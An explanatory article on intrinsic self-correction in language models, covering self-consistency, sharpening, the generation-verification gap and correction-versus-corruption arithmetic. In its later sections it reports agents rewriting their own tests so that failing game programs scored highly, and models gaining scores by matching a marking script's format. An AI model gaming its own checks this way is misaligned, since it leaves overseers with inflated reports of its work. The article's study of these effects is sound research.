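# Can language models improve their answers by judging themselves, without external feedback?

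## What counts as judging oneself without external feedback?

In research on large language models, self-correction means having a model review and revise its own output. It is appealing because human checkers are expensive, most real questions have no answer key, and a model can reread its work in seconds. Researchers disagree about how well it works. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, concluded that models at the time could not reliably fix their own reasoning and often made it worse. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, ran a similar test on five newer models and found gains on average, with the largest on logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check.

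Part of the disagreement is over what "self-correction" means. Papers have used the term for a model rereading its own solution, for a model fixing a program after seeing it crash, and for a model revising its answer until someone who knows the correct answer stops it once it is right.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far, and a decoding procedure picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities. Developers usually limit the candidates first, as Xiao and Zhu (2025) explain in *Foundations of Large Language Models*: top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling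 keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a threshold p. A setting called temperature divides the model's raw scores before they are converted into probabilities. If two candidate tokens have scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at temperature 0.5.

In one problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems used in much of this research, Terry eats two yogurts a day, the shop sells four for $5, and the task is to find how much he spends in 30 days. He needs 60 yogurts, or 15 packs, which cost $75. One sampled attempt might start from the cost per day and another from the number of packs. Each token depends on the earlier ones, so a small early difference can lead two attempts to use different methods, and an error in one may carry through to its final answer.

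Sampling from a model doesn't change its parameters, the numbers that determine its probabilities, but fine-tuning does. Developers train the model further on chosen examples, which makes similar text more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts, each attempt receives a score called a reward, and the update makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The reward can come from an answer key, from people, or from the model itself.

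### Where the line falls

External feedback is any information about a particular answer that did not come from the model that wrote it, such as a correct label, a test result, a tool's output, a person's comment or another model's verdict. Huang and colleagues call it intrinsic self-correction when a model revises its own answer without external feedback. Everything a model knows came from outside through training, but that knowledge doesn't count as external feedback because it isn't information about the particular answer.

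Some experiments use the known correct answer, called an oracle label, to decide whether the model should keep revising. This can be mistaken for self-correction without feedback because the model may never see the label, but the decision to stop or continue reveals whether its answer was right. A program that guesses at random on five-option questions is right 20% of the time. If it guesses again among the remaining options whenever its answer doesn't match the label, its score rises to 40% after the second guess and 60% after the third, without it judging any of its answers. Giving the model the correct answer is also external feedback. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) describes doing this deliberately with small models, on the reasoning that a model that can't find the flaw in its working when given the right answer is unlikely to find it without that answer.

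Running code counts as external feedback because a crash or failed test provides information about the program that the model did not supply. A calculator's output is external for the same reason. A model that only rereads its code gets no external feedback. For example, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) reviews a method in which a model explains its own program and compares the explanation with the task description, without using any outside information.

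Feedback from a second model is external, even if that model is the weaker of the two, but feedback from a fresh copy of the same model is not. The copy may judge differently because it hasn't seen the earlier conversation, but it has the same parameters and no additional information. Debate among several copies of one model isn't external feedback either. Fine-tuned critics are harder to classify. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, puts them in a separate category and notes that many were trained on more than 100,000 examples of feedback. If one fine-tuned model both writes and judges, its review of any given answer is intrinsic, even though its training as a reviewer relied on a good deal of outside judgement.

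Some general material reaches the model only after it has written its first answer. A written list of principles, such as the one a model uses to criticise its answers in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, refers to no particular answer, so a revision that uses it is still intrinsic. The same is true of a critique prompt that adds task instructions. But in both cases, comparing the revision with the first answer can be unfair, because only the revision had the extra material. Huang and colleagues examined a task from Self-Refine, a well-known 2023 method, in which the model had to write a text using 20 to 30 given words. The original prompt did not clearly require all of them, while the critique prompt had the model check for missing words. When Huang and colleagues moved the requirement into the original prompt, the unrevised text beat the earlier revised versions, and revising it made it worse.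 Kamoi and colleagues therefore call for a "best-possible" initial response, written with every instruction and resource that the reviewer will have. A system that consults a search engine only when checking fails this standard, because the search could have informed the first draft, and its feedback is also external.

Yang and colleagues define self-improvement more loosely, allowing teacher models and outside verifiers as long as the loop runs without people. A "self-improving" system in their sense may get all its useful feedback from outside itself.

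### Four forms of self-judgement

The least visible form is checking within a single answer. A model working on Terry's problem might write that 30 days at $5 comes to $150, then add that a pack lasts two days and correct the total to $75, without being prompted to review the answer. Stav and colleagues suggest that such silent checking may be one reason the strongest models in their tests gained less from a separate review. Developers can also build checking into generation. Yang and colleagues describe a method that detects tokens where the model's uncertainty jumps and adjusts the generation there, before an error spreads through the rest of the answer.

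In a critique-and-revise loop, the model answers, comments on its answer in a separate step, then uses the comment to rewrite the answer. It may repeat this several times. Some experiments, such as those by Stav and colleagues on logic puzzles and word games, skip the comment and go straight to a second answer. Huang and colleagues printed full transcripts from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model they tested in 2023, including one for Terry's problem. The model first calculated a cost of $2.50 a day and multiplied it by 30 days to get $75. When it was prompted to review the answer and find problems, its response reported a mistake, reasoned that one pack lasts two days, and multiplied $2.50 a day by 15 packs instead of 30 days to get $37.50.

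With the same prompt, the model corrected its answer to another question, about gift bags for a party, from $18 to $24. On a question about counting sheep, it apologised for a mistake, repeated the same sums, and reported that there were no problems. It may have apologised because a prompt to find problems implies that there are some.

Some methods choose among several attempts instead of rewriting one. The simplest is self-consistency, introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022). The model reasons through the same question many times, with sampling switched on. A script discards the reasoning, counts the final answers and returns the most common. If ten attempts at Terry's problem give $75 seven times, $37.50 twice and $150 once, the output is $75. With 40 attempts per question, self-consistency raised the accuracy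 of PaLM, a large Google model, on GSM8K from 56.5% under greedy decoding to 74.4%.

Calling this judging is a stretch, since the model never reads its own attempts. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave to the whole attempt, adjusted for length, and got 74.1%. The weights made almost no difference because the model gave its right and wrong solutions nearly equal probabilities. So agreement between attempts carried information that the probability of any single attempt did not. The method needs short answers that a script can match, and if a model makes the same mistake systematically, the vote will confirm it, as Yang and colleagues point out.

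Best-of-n uses a score instead of a count. The model produces n attempts, a scorer rates each one, and the highest-rated attempt becomes the output. This works for essays as well as sums. Best-of-n counts as self-judgement if the scores are the model's own ratings or some measure of its confidence, but not if they come from a separately trained verifier, which is external feedback. Kamoi and colleagues exclude both self-consistency and best-of-n from their definition of self-correction because neither refines a response, and treat them as baselines that a revision method should beat. Unlike revision, selection can only return an answer that one of the attempts already contained.

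The remaining form is training a model on its own verdicts. The answer key is replaced by a self-reward, which is a reward computed from the model's own judgement, confidence or majority vote. Suppose again that seven of ten attempts at Terry's problem end in $75. Training then makes those seven solutions, and others like them, more likely. If $37.50 had won the vote, training would have pushed the model towards multiplying the cost per day by the number of packs. Unlike a bad revision, which affects only one answer, a bad reward changes the parameters that produce every later answer.

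### Noticing, locating, repairing

Correcting an answer takes at least three abilities: noticing that something is wrong, locating the error, and repairing it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) made an early version of this split in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, separating finding a mistake from correcting the output. They collected step-by-step solutions from a Google model and had annotators mark the first faulty step. In one solution, the model had to sort four words alphabetically. It dropped "hypochlorite" from the list at the fourth step, but its final answer had all four words in the right order. A reviewer would have to check the steps, not just the answer, to notice the mistake.

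In the gift-bag problem, GPT-3.5 noticed that its answer was wrong and corrected it, but misidentified the error. Christina invites 16 people and needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, because a quarter of guests don't turn up. Bags cost $2 each. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the quarter who wouldn't come, leaving 12, and then multiplied by 0.75 as well, so it counted the no-shows twice. Its critique blamed the claim that she needs 0.75 bags per invited guest, which the problem states, yet the revised answer was right. With Terry's yogurts, the failure came earlier, when the critique found an error in a correct answer.

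Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, measured error detection and correction separately on harder GSM8K problems. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, flagged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions, yet it fixed 43 of the 148 when a separate prompt asked it to verify and correct. GPT-3.5 flagged 137 of 168 and fixed 45. It seems that a model can fix an error without recognising it, presumably by solving the problem again and happening to get it right. GPT-3.5's detection figure may overstate its ability to spot errors, because Li ran the detection test only on wrong solutions, and a model that flagged every solution would have scored 100%.

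A result may show less than it appears to if outside help enters at any of these points. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built a system in which the model writes its reasoning as discrete steps, picks out the first bad one, and resumes from the step before it. They reported gains of 20–40% in runs where an oracle noticed the errors and the model located and repaired them. When the model did all three, they still found a net gain.

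Even if a model could do all three, a question that Huang and colleagues raise at the start of their paper would remain: if the model can give the better answer, why didn't it give that answer in the first place? The same parameters produced both $18 and $24 for Christina's gift bags. The only outside input between the two answers was a generic request to look for problems, which didn't mention gift bags or guests. Huang and colleagues suspect that on reasoning tasks such a request adds nothing useful, and can lead a model away from an answer that was already the best it had. Kamoi and colleagues say the simplest form of self-correction rests on a more hopeful hypothesis, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. They found support for this only in tasks where checking is exceptionally easy. If the hypothesis does hold in those tasks, whatever the review contributes was already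 somewhere in the model when it wrote the first answer.

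## If no new information comes in, where could an improvement come from?

A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, seems to rule out any improvement when no new information comes in. If someone has evidence Y about an unknown X and computes any Z from Y, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y), where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Processing may make the evidence easier to use, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) explains, but it can't add information about X.

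Self-criticism is processing of this kind. When a model reviews its answer to Terry's problem, it works from the question, its parameters, its earlier text and random draws. None of these is new evidence about the right answer, so however many rounds of review the model does, it can't end up with more information about that answer than the question and the parameters contained at the start.

That limit still leaves room for improvement, because it applies to the question and the parameters together, and the first answer may have used very little of the information they contain. In Terry's case, the question alone determines the answer. The inequality also doesn't account for the work needed to extract information. By its measure, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 adds no information, because the number already determines them. But finding them by hand means trying one divisor after another,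 while checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes a single multiplication.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the classical theory misleads here because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For a limited observer, computation can make usable what was only technically present. One example is AlphaZero, which reached superhuman play using only the rules of a game and its own practice. The rules and the learning algorithm are short to write down, so by classical measures, the trained network contains almost no information. But AlphaZero could also rely on perfect feedback. Chojecki (2025) notes in *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play* that the rules of Go determine the result of every game without error, and that open-ended tasks have nothing comparable. A language model without external feedback has to judge its answers itself.

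### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), a different group from the Huang and colleagues in the last section, answer this objection for language models in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*. They accept that a model can't create information by training on its own output, but propose that it can extract "hidden knowledge", which it has but can't easily produce, so that the gain is computational.

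They call this extraction "sharpening", which means shifting a model's probability toward answers it already rates highly. The rating could be a written verdict or a majority vote, but their theory uses the simplest self-reward, log π(y|x). The term π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes the whole response y given the prompt x, which is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in y. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum without changing the ranking of responses.

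A model may need help to write the response to which it gives the highest probability, because it writes one token at a time. Suppose a response has two tokens, and the first is A with probability 60% or B with 40%. After A, the model splits its probability evenly between two continuations, so each complete response has a probability of 30%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that response 36%. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, starts with A and so misses the most probable response. Calculating the probability of a given response takes little compute, but finding the most probable response is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which no fast method is known.

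Best-of-n can do the search each time the model answers, using the self-reward as its score. Huang, Block and colleagues also analyse two ways of training the result into the model, so that the search doesn't have to be repeated for later users. SFT-Sharpening (from "supervised fine-tuning") runs best-of-n on many prompts and fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers. RLHF-Sharpening uses the method of reinforcement learning from human feedback, with the self-reward in place of human ratings. It maximises the self-reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the original model.

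RLHF-Sharpening uses log π(y|x) as the reward, and its ideal result is a model whose probabilities are proportional to π(y|x) raised to the power 1 + 1/β. If a model splits its probability 60:40 between two responses and β is 0.25, the power is 5 and the split becomes about 88:12. The calculation doesn't depend on which response is correct, so if the 60% response was wrong, the model now gives the wrong answer about 88% of the time.

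Sharpening therefore requires that high self-reward goes with being right and that the model already gives its best response a reasonable probability. Huang, Block and colleagues assume the first condition in their theory and test it separately. They call the second coverage and measure it by averaging 1/π(y\*|x) over prompts, where y\* is the most probable response. If y\* has a probability of 1 in 100, it takes about 100 samples to get it once. They prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and computes their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with this average. SFT-Sharpening comes close to the best possible rate. RLHF-Sharpening can sometimes avoid this dependence by deliberately exploring unusual responses, given further assumptions about the model.

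To test whether more probable answers are more likely to be correct, researchers took 50 samples per question from small and mid-sized models, on mathematics, logic and science questions, and returned the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every pairing of model and task. It also beat greedy decoding for every model on at least one dataset, and on every dataset for at least one model, but it did worse than greedy decoding for some pairings. In weaker models, such as a 3-billion-parameter Llama, probability was a poor guide to correctness. In other cases the method favoured short responses that left out useful working, because each extra token lowers a response's probability. Adjusting for length or taking a majority vote generally gave larger gains. Most of the benefit came from the first 10 or 20 samples.

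Nearly every question had at least one correct response among 50 samples, so these models seem to have lacked judgement more than knowledge. Some of that result is luck, though, because several of the tasks were true-or-false or multiple-choice, and 50 blind guesses at a true-or-false question will almost certainly include the right answer.

SFT-Sharpening also improved on greedy decoding in all four model-benchmark pairings the team tried. The largest relative gain was 19%, for Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini on the MATH benchmark, and the smallest was 2%, for the same model on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because the team chose pairings where best-of-50 had already done well and reported the best checkpoint from each training run.

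### The generation-verification gap

Checking its own answers helps a model only if it passes a larger share of the right ones than of the wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and then passes 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That leaves 48 right and 16 wrong, so 75% of the passed answers are right. If it passes 80% of both kinds, it leaves 48 right and 32 wrong, and accuracy stays at 60%. If it passes 80% of the right answers but 90% of the wrong ones, accuracy among those passed falls to about 57%.

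So filtering helps only if right answers pass more often than wrong ones. The accuracy of the verdicts can be misleading, because a check that passes everything is correct 60% of the time here and changes nothing. The 75% applies only to the 64 answers that passed. To improve on the other 36, the model has to try again, which doesn't help on questions where it never finds the right answer.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure of this called the generation-verification gap. It is the average quality of a model's answers after filtering or reweighting them by the judge's scores, minus the average quality before. In the first case above, the gap is 15 percentage points. The paper also defines a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement and then averages over questions. If the 100 answers were all attempts at one question,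 the relative gap would be 15/40, or 37.5%. This adjustment matters because a model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its remaining errors are probably subtle.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per prompt, had the same model judge each response once, and compared accuracy before and after filtering. They used base models, which have not been trained as assistants, because assistant training may already include some self-improvement. The judge either labelled an answer correct or incorrect, wrote its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score, or compared answers in a knockout tournament.

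They conclude that the smallest models can't improve themselves. Their GSM8K results clearly support this for the smallest Qwen-1.5 model, which gained less than half a point under every kind of check and lost accuracy under most. The results for other small models are less clear. The smallest Qwen-2, for example, gained 4.6 points with one setting of the simple correct-or-incorrect check, but less than one point when it reasoned first.

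Among larger models, the relative gap grew with pre-training computation, at least for some kinds of check. When Qwen-1.5 models reasoned and then gave a score, the relative gap rose from about zero at 0.5 billion parameters to 15% at 72 billion. The plain gap showed no such trend. It was 2.1 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 2.5 for the largest, although the largest had much less room to improve. Song and colleagues did not reliably find the same pattern in models with assistant training.

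Repeating the process soon stopped helping. When Song and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned models on the answers that passed, the gap on GSM8K fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at every model size. The models' answers also became less varied. After training, a model was more likely to get a question right in a few attempts but less likely to get it right at least once in many. Song and colleagues suggest that the judge failed to recognise rare correct answers, so training concentrated the model on common wrong ones. The loss of variety disappeared when they filtered with the answer key, but remained when a much larger model did the judging. This suggests that the loss came from wrong answers passing the filter, not simply from the model training on its own text.

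Their experiment also shows that self-improvement is easy to overstate. After one round, two of the models scored higher than filtering alone could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the format the marking script expected.

Self-checking helped little or not at all on some tasks. On trivia questions, the checks that Song and colleagues tried never raised accuracy by as much as one point, although the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% correctly. They reason that recognising a fact takes the same knowledge as stating it. On four-by-four sudoku, filtering raised the largest Qwen-2 from 9% to 26%, but most models gained nothing. Checking a finished grid is easy in theory, but it may still be too hard for those models.

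The gap grew with model size in that study, whose models date from 2024 or earlier, but this does not seem to hold for the reasoning models that followed. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and calculated the gap in the same way, as accuracy among passed answers minus accuracy before checking. Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 models gained almost nothing from judging their own answers. One likely reason, which Stav and colleagues also suspected of their strongest models, is that they already check as they go. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the Qwen3 outputs and 73% of the DeepSeek ones, against 1–2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Counting phrases can't prove that this is the cause, but if it is, the first answer already includes the benefit of self-judgement, and comparing it with a second answer won't detect that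 benefit.

### Can a model recognise a fact it can't recall?

The trivia result looks less conclusive in light of *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026). The researchers taught models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. Throughout training, they tested whether the models could give the answer and whether they could tell if a proposed answer was correct. In all four model families, the models learned to recognise a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, recall collapsed while recognition faded more slowly.

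This suggests that a model with too little exposure to a fact can neither state nor recognise it, one with more exposure can only recognise it, and one with enough can do both. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 about share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers from different years. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the correct score half the time, but when judging scores it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of wrong ones.

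If those rates held for the model's own guesses, filtering would raise its accuracy from 50% to about 87%. The gain would probably be much smaller, because the wrong scores in that test were altered versions of the true ones, not the model's own mistakes. A model is more likely to judge a wrong answer correct if it produced that answer itself. Song and colleagues tested models on their own wrong answers, which may be why they found no gap. Davidson and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves answers.

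Models also have trouble checking facts that change. After the researchers replaced an invented fact with a new version, models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both versions when checking, and a check like that can't remove outdated answers. More reasoning didn't meaningfully improve either recall or overall recognition in the frontier models. The computational account would predict this, because a model can multiply numbers or find a proof by thinking for longer, but it can't work out the score of a basketball game that way.

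### When the writer and the judge make the same mistakes

The rate at which wrong answers pass depends on why they are wrong, though the arithmetic above treats it as fixed. Suppose that of the 40 wrong answers, 20 are slips, such as a miscopied number, and 20 come from a misconception. The model catches most slips on a second look and passes only 2. It still has the misconception when it checks the others, so it passes 14 of them. In total it passes 16 of the 40 wrong answers, the same 40% as before.

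Now suppose that better training removes the slips, so that the model is right 80 times out of 100 and the 20 remaining errors are all misconceptions. If it judges each kind of answer as it did before, it passes 64 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and accuracy rises only from 80% to 82%. The gain from checking has dropped from 15 points to 2. This gain shrinks as the errors the model makes in writing answers overlap more with those it makes in judging them.

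Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, measured the overlap directly in six fairly small models that answer questions about medical images. On average, the models accepted 71% of their own wrong answers. That could mean they were lenient in general, so Jin and colleagues had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each writer's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the judge had written it. A judge that accepts half of other models' wrong answers would therefore accept between 70% and 90% of its own.

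*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026), which also blames shared errors for the failure of self-correction, recommends judging answers in a fresh context and suggests that this can work even with the same model. In Jin and colleagues' tests, though, models that solved the problem again without seeing their wrong answer gave the same or a compatible one 79% of the time. They did somewhat better with a narrower check, in which the model identified a visible detail that would distinguish its answer from an alternative, then looked for that detail without being shown either answer. This caught 24% of the wrong answers the model had accepted, but also rejected 12% of the right ones. With no outside information, the gain must have come from asking a more useful question about the same image.

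The pattern also appears in larger models and in mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested whether models can find faulty steps in difficult mathematical solutions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at spotting errors in its own solutions than in those of the other models tested. Lu and colleagues found that the more similar two models' solutions were, the more often one model accepted the other's mistakes. They recommend using a judge from a different model family, although that counts as external feedback.

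### A limit on any internal check

Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, give a general limit on how well a system can judge its own changes. Suppose an agent proposes a new version of a program, and a check accepts or rejects it using only evidence the agent can see. Let P+ be the distribution of that evidence when the new version is at least as good as the old one, and P− the distribution when it is worse. If α is the chance of rejecting a good version and β the chance of accepting a bad one, then

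α + β ≥ 1 − TV(P+, P−).

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 if the evidence has the same distribution in both cases and 1 if the evidence is always enough to identify the case.

To prove this, let R be the set of all evidence that would make the check reject an answer. Then α is P+(R) and β is 1 − P−(R), so their sum is 1 − [P−(R) − P+(R)], and the bracketed difference can't be larger than TV. In the earlier example, the check that rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 40% of wrong ones has error rates that sum to 0.6, which is possible only if TV is at least 0.4. The check that accepts 80% of both right and wrong answers has error rates that sum to 1, which is no better than ignoring the evidence. If TV is 0.1, at least one of the two error rates must be 45% or more.

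The bound leaves open how large TV is, so it doesn't show that internal evidence is useless, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. In Terry's problem, the agent can see the question, which determines whether an answer is right, so TV is 1 and the bound allows a perfect check. Whether a particular model can carry out that check is again a question of computation. The bound is more restrictive when success depends on something the agent can't see.

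Guo and colleagues created that situation with Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model rewrote both a game-playing program and the tests used to judge it, while the researchers measured the program's actual play under conditions hidden from the model. Running the tests brought in some outside information, but the model decided what to test. Across seven models and five games, all 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, yet 15 played worse than random moves. GPT-5.5's program for Pong had a perfect score on its own tests but lost by the maximum margin in actual play.

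Stricter rules for the tests did not help much. In the game Breakout, the researchers tried one rule that allowed only changes that made the tests tougher, and another that required each program to beat a trivial opponent. Under each rule, four of six models ended up with worse programs than with no rule. A hidden outside check, which told the agent only whether each new version was accepted, improved the average result for all six models. Gemini 3 Flash went from 7.9 points to 30.0.

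But some of that improvement did not require outside judgement. The hidden check also kept the old program whenever it rejected a new one, and an internal check can do that too. In a smaller comparison, where four models made the same number of proposals under each condition, the average was 7.7 points with nothing protecting the old version, 13.9 when the agents' own tests decided whether to keep it, and 15.4 with the hidden check.

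## How can one tell whether a second pass helped?

The obvious test is to score a model's answers before and after it revises them. Researchers who did this in 2023 reached opposite conclusions, largely because they set up the comparison differently.

Early results were promising. Self-Refine, which uses a critique-and-revise loop, reported gains on several tasks. On the word-list task described earlier, for example, the share of required words that the model included rose from 44% to 67%. Another team, using a method called RCI, reported gains of about 7% on GSM8K and 15% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations.

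In October 2023, Huang and colleagues reran several of these experiments, giving each model up to two rounds of critique and revision. In one version, as in the RCI tests, they used an oracle label to stop the revision once the answer was right. In the other, the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

| Model and task | First answer | Revised with oracle label | One round without label | Two rounds without label |
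|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

Every score rose with the label and fell without it. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, did even worse on GSM8K, dropping from 62% to 36.5% over two rounds.

The label makes a gain almost certain because the model retries only its wrong answers and so can't spoil the right ones. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 eventually correctly answered 57% of the questions it had first missed. But each question has five options, so the random guesser described earlier would get half of its misses right in two more tries. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) uses a similar baseline for four-option questions. A model told that its answer is wrong would fix 33.3% of its errors by guessing blindly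 among the other three options. The share that models actually fixed varied, so being told about an error is not always enough to fix it.

GPT-3.5's sharp drop in accuracy on CommonSenseQA without the label may have had more to do with the prompt than with the model's judgement. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options are often relevant enough to seem plausible, and that asking the model to review its answer pushes it toward one of them. Other wordings didn't solve the problem. A prompt asking Llama-2 to verify its answer and explain why lowered its accuracy on GSM8K by only 4 points in the first round, compared with 18.5 for the default prompt. On CommonSenseQA, the same prompt lowered it by 40 points, more than any other prompt they tried.

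Revision also uses extra computation. Two rounds of review take five calls to the model, and using those calls another way might work better. Huang and colleagues tested this for debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and update their own. A single answer from GPT-3.5 was right on 76.7% of GSM8K questions. Three copies debating for two rounds, which takes nine responses, reached 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Debate beat a single answer, apparently because it drew on several attempts, but voting made better use of them. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of revision methods, likewise found that ordinary step-by-step reasoning gave competitive accuracy with less computation.

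The Self-Refine result is weak evidence because its first prompt was incomplete, as already described. With the original prompts, Huang and colleagues also found that revision raised the share of required words the model included, from 53.0% to 61.1%. When the first prompt contained the full instruction, the share fell from 81.8% before revision to 75.1% after it.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024 and found the same problems throughout. In Self-Refine, for example, some prompts for the first answer contained examples with wrong labels, while the revision prompts had appropriate instructions. Kamoi and colleagues concluded that no major study had shown models improving their answers through their own prompted feedback in a fair test on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as naming politicians born in New York, where the model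 can check each name separately.

They also point out that papers often merge the question of whether a model can improve on its own best first answer with the question of whether revision gives better final answers than other methods. Answering the second question requires comparing revision with strong alternatives such as majority voting, and many papers left out that comparison.

### Corrections and corruptions

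Even in a fair test, the change in accuracy combines two opposite effects. The correction rate, c, is the share of initially wrong answers that revision makes right. The corruption rate, γ, is the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong. If the initial accuracy is p, a fraction 1 − p of the answers start out wrong and revision fixes a share c of them, while a fraction p start out right and revision spoils a share γ of those. The change in accuracy is therefore

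Δ = (1 − p)c − pγ.

Reitich (2026) stresses in *Correction and Corruption* that this is exact accounting, not a theory of how models behave. It holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after revision.

Suppose revision fixes 30% of wrong answers (c) and spoils 5% of right ones (γ). If 60 out of 100 answers start out right, it fixes 12 of the 40 wrong answers and spoils 3 of the 60 right ones, for a gain of 9 points. If 95 start out right, it fixes an average of 1.5 of the 5 wrong answers and spoils 4.75 of the 95 right ones, for a loss of 3.25 points. The same rates produce a loss in the second case because there are fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil.

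Setting Δ to zero gives the break-even accuracy, b = c/(c + γ). Here it is 30/35, or about 86%. Above that level, revision with these rates lowers accuracy overall. The formula can also be written as Δ = (c + γ)(b − p), so the gain or loss is proportional to the distance between the starting accuracy and break-even.

When a model is already accurate, revision helps only if it corrupts very few right answers. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so the correction rate has to be more than three times the corruption rate. At 95% it has to be more than 19 times as high. Reitich notes that at this level even a 100% correction rate can't make up for a corruption rate above 1/19, about 5.3%.

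Errors may also get harder to fix as models improve. Li found that GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors while a more accurate model corrected only 16.7%, and suggested that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes. If this is generally true, better models start closer to the break-even accuracy, at which a second pass corrupts as many answers as it fixes. Correcting a smaller share of errors also lowers that break-even point, unless the models corrupt a smaller share of their correct answers too.

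A high correction rate doesn't show that a model recognised its errors. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 30% chance on each of another 50, so it gets 60 right on average. If it ignores its first answers and solves everything again, it will fix about 15 of the 40 wrong answers, a correction rate of 37.5%. It will also spoil about 15 of the 60 right ones, a corruption rate of 25%, and its accuracy will stay at 60%.

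Papers often report only the accuracy before and after revision, which doesn't show how often the model fixed wrong answers or spoiled right ones. In GPT-4's first round on GSM8K, the number of right answers fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. Reitich worked out that GPT-4 could have fixed anywhere from none to all nine of its wrong answers, while spoiling between 8 and 17 right ones. In the run with oracle labels, the procedure left right answers alone, so the rise from 191 to 195 means that GPT-4 fixed exactly four wrong ones.

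The missing counts also affect the strength of the evidence. If GPT-4 spoiled eight answers and fixed none, chance is an unlikely explanation, because a split at least that lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time if spoiling and fixing were equally likely. If it spoiled 17 and fixed nine, the net loss is still eight, but a split at least that lopsided would occur about 17% of the time. McNemar's test, a standard test for before-and-after comparisons, applies this logic by comparing the numbers of answers that switched in each direction and leaving out those that stayed right or stayed wrong.

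### Repeated rounds

The same arithmetic predicts what happens over several rounds, provided that the rates stay constant. In each round, a wrong answer becomes right with probability c and a right answer becomes wrong with probability γ, whatever happened earlier. This is a two-state Markov chain, a process in which the next state depends only on the current one. If pₜ is the accuracy after t rounds, then

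pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c.

Each round multiplies the gap between the model's accuracy and the break-even accuracy by 1 − c − γ. If c is 30% and γ is 5%, the gap shrinks by about a third per round. A model that starts at 60% goes to 69%, 75% and 79%, and levels off at 86%. A model that starts at 95% falls to 92%, 90% and 88%, and levels off at the same point. So c/(c + γ) is both the accuracy above which a round does harm and the accuracy that the model approaches over many rounds.

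An oracle label reduces the corruption rate to zero. Accuracy then climbs toward 100% over repeated rounds as long as the model fixes some errors, even by luck. With a correction rate of 30% per round, ten rounds would raise accuracy from 60% to about 99%.

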